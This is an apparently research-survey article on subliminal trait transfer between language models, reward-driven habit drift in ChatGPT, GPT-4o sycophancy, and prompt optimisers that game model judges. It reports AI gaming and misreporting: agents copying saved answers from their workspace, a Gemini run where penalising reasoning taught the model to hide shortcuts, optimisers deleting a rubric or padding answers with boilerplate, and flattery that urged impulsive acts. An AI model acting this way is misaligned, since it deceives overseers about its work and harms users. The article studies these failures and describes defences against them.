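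To see why, let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights and $L$ the loss that taught the teacher its trait. The teacher moves by $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$ is the direction that lowers $L$ fastest. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those prompts shift by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step $s$ and the resulting change in $L$ are

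$$s = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad \nabla L \cdot s = -\,\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A square can't be negative, so the teacher's loss can't rise. The argument needs the same $J$ for both models, which they have because they share weights, a point that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also relies on.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a + b$, and its fondness for owls is $b$. The teacher raises $b$ by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. A student with the same structure matches that output by raising both weights by 0.5, which makes it fonder of owls even though its data never mentioned them. An unrelated student whose number output is $a - b$ matches the same rise by raising $a$ by 0.5 and lowering $b$ by 0.5, which makes it less fond of owls.

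Under the theorem, the student doesn't move towards the trait if the number prompts reveal nothing about the teacher's change, because $J\Delta$ is then zero. The theorem's guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps need not stay aligned, and that a teacher that has moved far from its starting point may pass on a smaller share of what it learned.

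*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examined the later training steps in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's auxiliary outputs. About 78% of these steps pointed at least slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The small effects still accumulated, and accuracy averaged 55%, well above chance, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

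The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas in most of the language experiments only its prompt has. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cover that case. If the prompt $s^\star$ produced the data, the expected training loss under any other prompt $s$ is

$$\text{loss}(s) = \text{constant} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s^\star)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

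The divergence is zero when $s = s^\star$, so no prompt predicts the numbers better than the one that produced them. In principle, then, one could infer the instruction to love owls from the numbers. Whether a student learns anything from them depends on how it is trained.

### The LoRA dispute

Most experiments with open models don't train all the weights. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

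$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The number $r$ is the *rank*. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 addition has only 64,000.

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank used to train the student and found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while a preference for eagles needed a much higher rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

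Feng and colleagues found a flaw in Nief and colleagues' comparison, which used one learning rate for every rank even though low ranks need larger ones. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

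With 500,000 examples, however, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too. The examples had to be different ones. High-rank students that went through the same 10,000 examples 40 times still showed less transfer than students that went through 25,800 twice. (The completions in that set of 10,000 came from shared random seeds, the flaw that Liu and Han had traced in collapse experiments, but a fresh set gave similar results.)

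Researchers also disagreed about the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately. The table shows whether a preference transferred in each team's experiments.

| Experiments | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | No | Yes |
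| Blank and colleagues | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, with enough data | Yes, with enough data |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

The second row refers to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Two teams have now seen transfer without LoRA, so it can't be merely a LoRA artefact, though LoRA makes transfer much easier on small datasets.

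Feng and colleagues think this happens because restricting a student favours simple solutions. With few examples, an unrestricted student can memorise the numbers, but a restricted one has to find a simple change that fits them all, and a general preference for cats may be such a change. In support of this, penalising large weight changes raised a rank-256 student to about the level of an ordinary rank-8 one. They expect more complicated traits to need higher ranks, but have only preliminary evidence.

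### A direction in the teacher's activity

Blank and colleagues asked what the student learns. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. The team calculated a steering vector for each trait by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt.

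They then tested whether this vector carries the trait. When they removed it from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the prompt, students did acquire the preference. Training gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half, but not all, of the acquired behaviour.

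This also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired a preference for those whose vector could change the original model's stated preference. They did not acquire a preference for any of the four animals whose vector had no effect.

The steering-vector account describes what changes inside the student, while the LoRA dispute is about which training setups produce that change, so the two are compatible. Nief and colleagues similarly found that, at low ranks, the single strongest direction in the trained weights reproduced most of the effect. The claim by Blank and colleagues that the effect needs low-rank training and an adaptive optimiser doesn't hold up. They suspected that under plain SGD a few very large gradients drown out a weak but consistent signal, but the later results suggest that the student can still learn the signal from enough varied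 data.

### Traits that travel together

A student doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to prefer, then measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and in 508 of those a closely related answer did. An audit that tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a change.

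An early theory held that particular words and numbers are *entangled*, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. In the same data, across twelve settings, two measures based on entangled items had correlations of between −0.13 and 0.44 with actual transfer. A measure based on steering the model with the teacher's vector correlated more strongly, at between 0.35 and 0.81.

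### Putting the hidden trait into words

The prompt that best predicts the data is the one that produced them, so Hu and colleagues built SALVE, a program that searches for that prompt. It first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of a system prompt. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. With four animal datasets, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that it builds on did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods did so in none.

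SALVE also identified the teacher's preferred animal from data that had barely affected the students. These students, two Llama models, showed almost no subliminal learning under the usual training method. When the team trained only the *embeddings*, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers, the preference appeared in these students too. A dataset that seems harmless after one trial run may therefore not be harmless under another training method.

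The search was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt, perhaps because some changes to a model are hard to express in a few sentences.

### Filters, mixtures and unrelated teachers

Filtering by content can't remove a preference that has no visible content, and ordinary language offers more ways to carry a trait unnoticed. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher with a fondness for something such as the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. A judge that had been told the target removed even subtle references to it, yet students still acquired the preference, including students from other model families. Later work found faint traces of meaning in the remaining answers that people and models could often spot, so a better content filter might help with such answers, though it wouldn't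 help with the numbers.

Selecting data can also pass on a trait. *Logit-linear selection* takes existing comparisons between answers and keeps those where a trait prompt most increases a model's preference for the winning answer. Hu and colleagues used it to choose 25,000 comparisons out of 740,000, with a prompt describing either a flatterer or an evil AI. Training on the selected comparisons made all five students more sycophantic or more misaligned, including four that were unrelated to the model that did the selecting. A model used only to filter training data could have a similar influence.

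Mixing in unrelated data weakens the effect. Hu and colleagues replaced part of each number dataset with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher, and the student's preference shrank as the biased share fell. SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same biased share at which students' preferences began to change. These datasets all had 10,000 examples. Feng and colleagues found that more varied data strengthens transfer, so a small biased share of a very large dataset might still matter.

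Using a teacher from a different model family protects better against this transfer, but not completely. Tang and colleagues counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was, and measured how far each student's probability exceeded that of its matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
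|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

With sampled numbers, a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. With soft labels, a different starting point did little to prevent transfer. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. The student's text contained no animal names, but the teacher's probabilities still included them. Removing those names from the training loss greatly reduced the transfer.

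A KL penalty, a standard way to limit reward hacking, can make this problem worse. When Feng and colleagues strengthened the penalty in DPO training on selected comparisons, the hidden preference transferred more strongly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes a more specific control that tracks and limits the student's movement along the trait's direction during training.

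### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives a chain of models. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher had generated, after filtering them. That student's numbers were used to train the next student, and so on. Across three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after the first step and to 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

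Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls once in 180 answers, so a behavioural test run this way would have missed the trait. But their activations were still shifted in the teacher's direction on every test question. When the team added the shift from one of these students to the original model, that model began to mention owls even without the prompt.

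The chains may overstate how well traits survive, because the team chose two of the three chains for having teachers whose numbers mostly passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every test answer, yet the share of their number replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher replied mostly in words rather than numbers, so the filter left little to train on and the trait disappeared in the next generation. A format filter can stop a trait by removing most of the data, even though it can't detect the trait in what remains.

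The preference for owls faded instead of growing because nothing in these chains rewarded it and every student started from the original weights. A loop that keeps training the same weights, or that rewards the trait at some stage, could behave differently.

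## How a style reward spread creature words through OpenAI's models

Over several versions of ChatGPT, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A reward encouraged this habit, unlike the preference for owls. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to training for one optional personality, which produced only a small share of ChatGPT's answers.

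### Tracing the words

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to check those too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it's unclear how often a typical user saw either word. At the time, the company did not find the rise especially alarming.

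A bigger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. It found the words concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The system prompt for Nerdy asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher than in the rest of ChatGPT by a factor of

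$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The prompt alone could explain part of this gap, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

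The comparison was between answers to the same task, so it can't be explained by some tasks having both more goblins and higher scores. But it doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the extra reward. An answer with a goblin in it is probably playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblin with something duller and scoring the answer again would have helped to settle this, but OpenAI didn't report such a test or the size of the advantage. The words would have spread whether or not they earned the reward themselves, because reinforcement learning makes every token of a high-scoring answer more likely.

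OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model, a prompted judge or something else. A model of some kind seems likely because playfulness is hard to score with a fixed rule, but that is a guess. Nothing indicates that the reward changed during training, so the evidence shows drift only in the policy.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. It tracked the creature words during training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. In an invented example, the words might have gone from appearing in 2% of answers to 6% with the prompt, and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it.

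This would be expected if training had made the words more likely in general. Suppose an update adds the same amount $\delta$ to a word's log-odds under every prompt. The word's odds then grow by a factor of $e^{\delta}$, and if the word is rare, its frequency grows by almost the same factor. With $\delta = 1.1$, a rare word becomes about three times as common with either prompt, although it remains much more common with the Nerdy one. By contrast, the animal preferences that small Qwen models picked up from number sequences nearly disappeared when experimenters removed the default prompt.

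The matching increases are good evidence that the habit spread within a single model. They aren't conclusive, because OpenAI trains its models with several rewards and another one could also have favoured creature words. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly. OpenAI reported no such run and said only that its evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

### From one model to the next

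OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps. The evidence for the early steps is better than for the last.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
| Some rewarded answers contain creature words | The reward tended to favour such answers in 76.2% of datasets |
| The model uses the words more often during training | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt |
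| The model's answers go into fine-tuning data | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| Fine-tuning makes the words more common still | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI did not isolate the cause |

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, so its higher rate of creature words can't come from users choosing that prompt. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the source of the habit, so the model could have learned the words from the fine-tuning examples, from a reward in its own reinforcement learning, or from both. Four small training runs could separate these causes by covering each combination of the reward on or off and the creature examples kept or removed.

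The owl preference faded without a reward, which is some evidence that the reward mattered more here than the reused text. But the students in that experiment all started from the original weights, and OpenAI does not say how GPT-5.5's starting weights relate to GPT-5.4's.

A word search could find this habit in the training data, unlike the hidden preferences in subliminal learning. The search had to cover more than the first two words, because OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, although it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

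### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. This drop tells us little about the model's weights, because two thirds of the uses of "goblin" in ChatGPT had come from Nerdy answers. Withdrawing the Nerdy prompt could have removed most of them even if the model's underlying tendency to use the word hadn't changed.

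The company also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction changes what the model writes without removing the learned habit. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

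Removing the reward should matter most for later models. If OpenAI had filtered the data but kept the reward, reinforcement learning could have brought the words back. The April 2026 account has no results from a model trained with both changes, so it can't show how much each one helped.

### Measuring why a trait spreads

A reward can make a trait more common even if the trait does nothing to earn it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's answers. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training update changes an answer's probability. Since $\omega$ averages 1, the change in the trait is

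$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose 1% of answers mention goblins and each update makes those answers 1% more likely on average. The share rises to 1.01% after one update and 2.7% after 100, an increase of about 170%. A preference too small to notice in any one update can therefore produce a rise like the one OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1.

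The equation gives the same result whether the reward favours goblins or something that often appears with them. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the reward depended only on a hidden quality. A trait with no effect on the reward still became more common if it was positively correlated with that quality, and less common if the correlation was negative.

They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right a quarter of the time or less, changing the hint had almost no effect on the models' answers. The equation accounted for the change to within about three percentage points. Following a hint that is often right helps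 a model earn rewards, so this behavior is closer to a learned shortcut than to a trait carried along by chance, while the goblin mentions could have been either.

The equation is true by definition when its terms are known exactly, which makes the close match less impressive. The experiments do show that researchers can estimate those terms from a sample of answers. But researchers can't yet use the equation to forecast a training run, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model.

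Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. OpenAI's audit of the goblin case showed which way one reward tended to push, but didn't measure how much of the rise in creature words that reward caused.

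Covariance would be convenient for this because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. For a small update, $\omega - 1$ is roughly the sum of a part due to the Nerdy reward and parts due to the other rewards, and the covariance of each part with $s$ gives that reward's share of the rise. This analysis would need saved versions of the model and a record of each reward's scores, which OpenAI may have but outsiders don't.

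### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a more serious problem with a reward. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

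The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change could reverse the effect of training. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the main reward and 1.5 points higher on user feedback. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, flattery changes the total by

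$$0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 1.5 = -0.25$$

and training discourages it. If the main reward's weight falls to 55%, the total changes by +0.125 and training encourages flattery, although neither reward has changed.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Those results partly repeated what training had already rewarded, because OpenAI's user trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An agreeable answer could therefore do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training.

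In both cases, OpenAI rewarded something reasonable and got a side effect it wasn't measuring. But the errors had different sources. Flattery probably grew because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a more accurate model of their ratings wouldn't have solved the problem. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Nothing in its account suggests that the flattery passed to another model through reused answers.

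### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers penalise a known unwanted trait by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward, though they did not test this. It might work well for goblins, because the word is most of the problem and is easy to detect. A penalty is riskier when it targets only a sign of the problem, because the model can learn to drop the sign and keep the behaviour.

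This happened at Google when a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

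This small run did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run, also at Google, the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run. Anyone who monitored that run by counting open admissions would have concluded that the model was improving.

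OpenAI's filter for creature words poses a milder version of the same risk. It can remove mentions of goblins from the training data but leave the overfamiliar tone that users first complained about.

### Company reports as evidence

Evidence about commercial models often has to come from the companies that train them, because outsiders can't inspect the rewards, the fine-tuning data or most of the conversations. Only OpenAI, for example, could search GPT-5.5's training examples for goblins. Such reports are good evidence that a problem occurred in a real system. OpenAI's GPT-4o account is also more credible because the company admits that it launched the update after some of its own testers had felt something was wrong.

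The three published cases are much weaker evidence of how common such problems are, and they can't give a rate for one company or for the industry. Companies choose which incidents to investigate and publish, and they risk less by publishing a funny story about goblins than a dangerous failure. They may never investigate a habit that has no memorable word attached to it.

Google's report includes a comparison run, while OpenAI's two explanations are based on audits and on judgments made after the event. Other researchers can test the proposed mechanisms in small open models, as Soubki and colleagues did, but they can't repeat the original training to check whether the company identified the right cause.

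Faster disclosure could make the published record less selective. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a framework in September 2026 for publishing misalignment reports sooner, even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. The first six reports included 27 cases in which an unreleased model, while summarising its work during training, wrote what amounted to rogue instructions for its future self. Early explanations may be less certain, however, and need revision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the 2025 update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Within days, it described a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

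## Rewriting prompts to please a model judge

A prompt optimiser automatically writes and tests instructions like the one people at OpenAI wrote to suppress goblins in Codex. The model's weights stay frozen, so any drift is in its prompt, and sometimes in the judge's prompt too.

### How a prompt optimiser works

Most prompt optimisers repeatedly run a model on test cases, grade its answers, diagnose the failures, rewrite the prompt, and keep the new version if it scores better. They differ mainly in what they show the rewriting model. OPRO shows it earlier prompts with their scores, while TextGrad gives it written criticism of the answers (Darshan and Divekar, 2026, *When Gradients Collide*). GEPA has a model study records of what went wrong, and it keeps several prompts, each of which does best on different cases.

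The grade can come from an answer key or a program, but tasks such as reviewing contracts usually need a model judge. If the judge consistently overrates some feature of the answers, the optimiser can add an instruction to the prompt that asks for that feature. The instruction affects every answer the model gives with that prompt.

### The optimiser that deleted the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on several months of running such loops in production. It covers ten sets of test cases, nine for reviewing contracts and legal documents and one for rating code.

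In an early prototype, the optimiser was tuning the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser proposed a prompt that replaced the entire scoring rubric with a short placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the program that read its output silently recorded a 3 for each missing one. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the loop adopted the new prompt. Only a human audit caught the mistake.

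A judge can lower its average error by giving every program the same score. Suppose four programs have reference scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1. A judge that gives every program a 3 has an average error of 0.5, even though its scores don't distinguish the best program from the worst. Stopping the run when a rating was missing would have prevented this particular failure. A measure that also checked whether better code got higher ratings would have protected against constant guesses more generally.

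Wahi's scoring program could also crash and give a sound prompt a score of zero. One rewritten prompt asked for a list of findings, but the program expected a single record and crashed, even though the model's findings were correct.

### Boilerplate, a wrong label and cached answers

One judge in the legal work compared the agent's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's. The judge relied heavily on stock terms and had failed at least one correct explanation because it lacked the expected phrase. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent surrounded every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding problems did not change.

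Precision measures whether the agent flags the right problems, so it can't show by itself that the explanations didn't improve. But repeating the same boilerplate for every clause could hardly explain any of them. Some of the original failures were probably unfair, so the score is hard to interpret both before and after the change.

In another case, the judge correctly followed a label that was wrong. A program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant if it didn't find a certain piece of text, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, it labelled an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In an ordinary test, the bad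 label would only have made one correct answer count as wrong, but here it led to the removal of rules that the agent needed for later agreements.

Attackers could exploit this dependence on feedback deliberately, since false feedback can steer an optimiser towards an unsafe prompt, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

In the most literal cheating, agents copied the expected answers without rewriting anything. Agents in early tests could read files in their workspace, and they found the answers in saved results from previous tests. On a set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%. When Wahi removed the saved results and the agents' access to files, the score was 68.1%, or 32 cases. Agents that copied scored 100% on all six affected sets, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs.

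A mistake in the test set revealed the copying. One case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do, so a perfect score was evidence of cheating. The clean scores may slightly understate the agents' ability because of problems caused by taking away their tools. In one clean run, four cases timed out, and in at least some of them the agent was still trying to open a reference file.

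### Checks that overrule the judge

Wahi responded with PROCTOR, a system that divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. A fourth, the orchestrator, is the only one with access to tools. It runs the tests and applies approved changes.

Mechanical checks can reject a draft before the Teacher sees it, and the Teacher can't overrule a rejection. The checks normally allow one new example and two edited instructions. They reject any draft that tells the agent to read files or run commands, or that breaks the required output format. If a draft passes the checks and the Teacher's review, the orchestrator applies it, repeats the tests, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

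For larger sets, the orchestrator also permanently hides some cases from the models that diagnose, draft and review. It reads only the overall score on these held-out cases, so details of individual failures can't leak into the prompt. On the largest set, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on 19 held-out ones. Most other sets had four to eight held-out cases or none, so held-out scores could reveal only large failures.

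Finally, Wahi plants cases that no honest agent can pass, like the one with the full stop. If an agent passes one, the system starts an investigation before anyone trusts the score.

These controls work better against some of the failures than others. A check on the output format should stop a prompt with no rubric, and agents without file access can't copy saved answers. But an instruction to add boilerplate doesn't break any mechanical rule, and it would also raise scores on held-out cases if the same judge graded them. Retesting wouldn't help with the tax rules either, as long as the wrong label remained. Catching those two failures requires a different judge or a person who examines the answers and labels.

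Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Draft told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| Draft added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing a change was clearly more reliable than having a model read it. The other numbers somewhat overstate how well the controls worked. The two drafts with too many examples may have followed their author's rules, which allowed three examples, while the mechanical check allowed only one. This count also includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that the automatic gate had approved it and a person caught it.

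Mechanical checks are worth having even if they rarely reject anything, because they take almost no compute. In the run on the largest set, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the tests.

The report is good evidence that these failures happen in real use, but it can't show how common they are. Wahi, its only author, describes a private system that outsiders can't inspect. The test sets contain between 9 and 100 cases, the pass rates come from single runs, and every model belongs to the same family. Wahi leaves the system's overall gains and a controlled comparison of PROCTOR with another optimiser to a companion paper.

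### How often optimised prompts game their criteria

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compares two prompt optimisers in a controlled test, TextGrad and the team's own method, also called PrefPO. The test used 148 writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 criticised them and rewrote the prompts. TextGrad keeps revising a single prompt. PrefPO has a judge compare the outputs of two prompts, then revises the losing prompt and adds the result to a pool.

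The team looked for *prompt hacking*, which it defined as adding unnecessary restrictions to make an answer more likely to pass. For example, TextGrad changed a requirement of at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, read each prompt three times and decided by majority vote whether it was a hack. PrefPO-Minimal is a version of PrefPO instructed to make only small changes.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacks | Tasks where all 20 answers passed | Average length compared with original |
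|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | | 1 |
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

Most of this hacking is probably milder than the boilerplate in Wahi's report. An answer with exactly 65 sentences satisfies a requirement for at least 50, and the user loses only some of the freedom the original task allowed. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so its percentages are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute rates.

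The comparison may favor PrefPO, because the judge had to check prompts line by line for extra restrictions, and TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long, which gave it more lines to flag. No people checked its verdicts. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because its changes don't accumulate in one prompt, but they did not test this.

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran TextGrad, GEPA and a third optimiser, MIPROv2, on question-answering tasks without any model judges. They rewarded only answers that matched the known ones. The starting prompt also told the model to give valid citations, keep answers short and in a fixed format, and say so when the text didn't contain the answer. Programs checked these requirements, but the optimisers didn't receive the results.

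On questions that required facts from several passages, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but so did the rate of citation failures, by 10.7 to 41.6 points. The extra failures came from responses that were cut off. The optimisers' prompts made the model reason at length before answering, and many responses reached the 200-token limit before the answer began. A rule fixed in advance counted any response with no readable answer as breaking every requirement, including citation. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, citation failures fell slightly below their starting rate, and accuracy rose further.

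The optimised prompts still made the model write its reasoning when it was supposed to give only the formatted answer, but they did not reduce compliance with the unscored requirements in general. With the 200-token limit, a strict check that accepted only prompts with no net increase in violations rejected every optimised prompt on this task, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost.

### When the judge's prompt changes too

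It can be hard to stop an optimiser from exploiting a judge by improving the judge's prompt. Wahi revised the code judge's instructions over four rounds, but the share of its ratings that exactly matched the reference scores never rose above its initial 46.3%. In the next round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged but made the judge give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. That is 28 of 54 programs compared with 25 at the start, a small difference for single runs. A model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

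Darshan and Divekar used TextGrad to tune a model judge's prompt for rating news summaries, using human ratings as the reference. In six of ten setups, no later prompt beat the starting instruction to rate each summary from 1 to 5. In one setup that didn't check new prompts against separate human ratings, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven steps. Rejecting prompts that did worse on this check stopped the decline but usually didn't improve the judge.

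Unlike both of these loops, a loop that changes the judge's prompt whenever this raises the other model's score has no outside standard. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DecoEvo*, tested such a loop with two evolving prompts, one with advice on answering questions and the other with advice on writing the rubrics used to grade the answers. The same frozen model answered the questions, wrote the rubrics and graded the answers.

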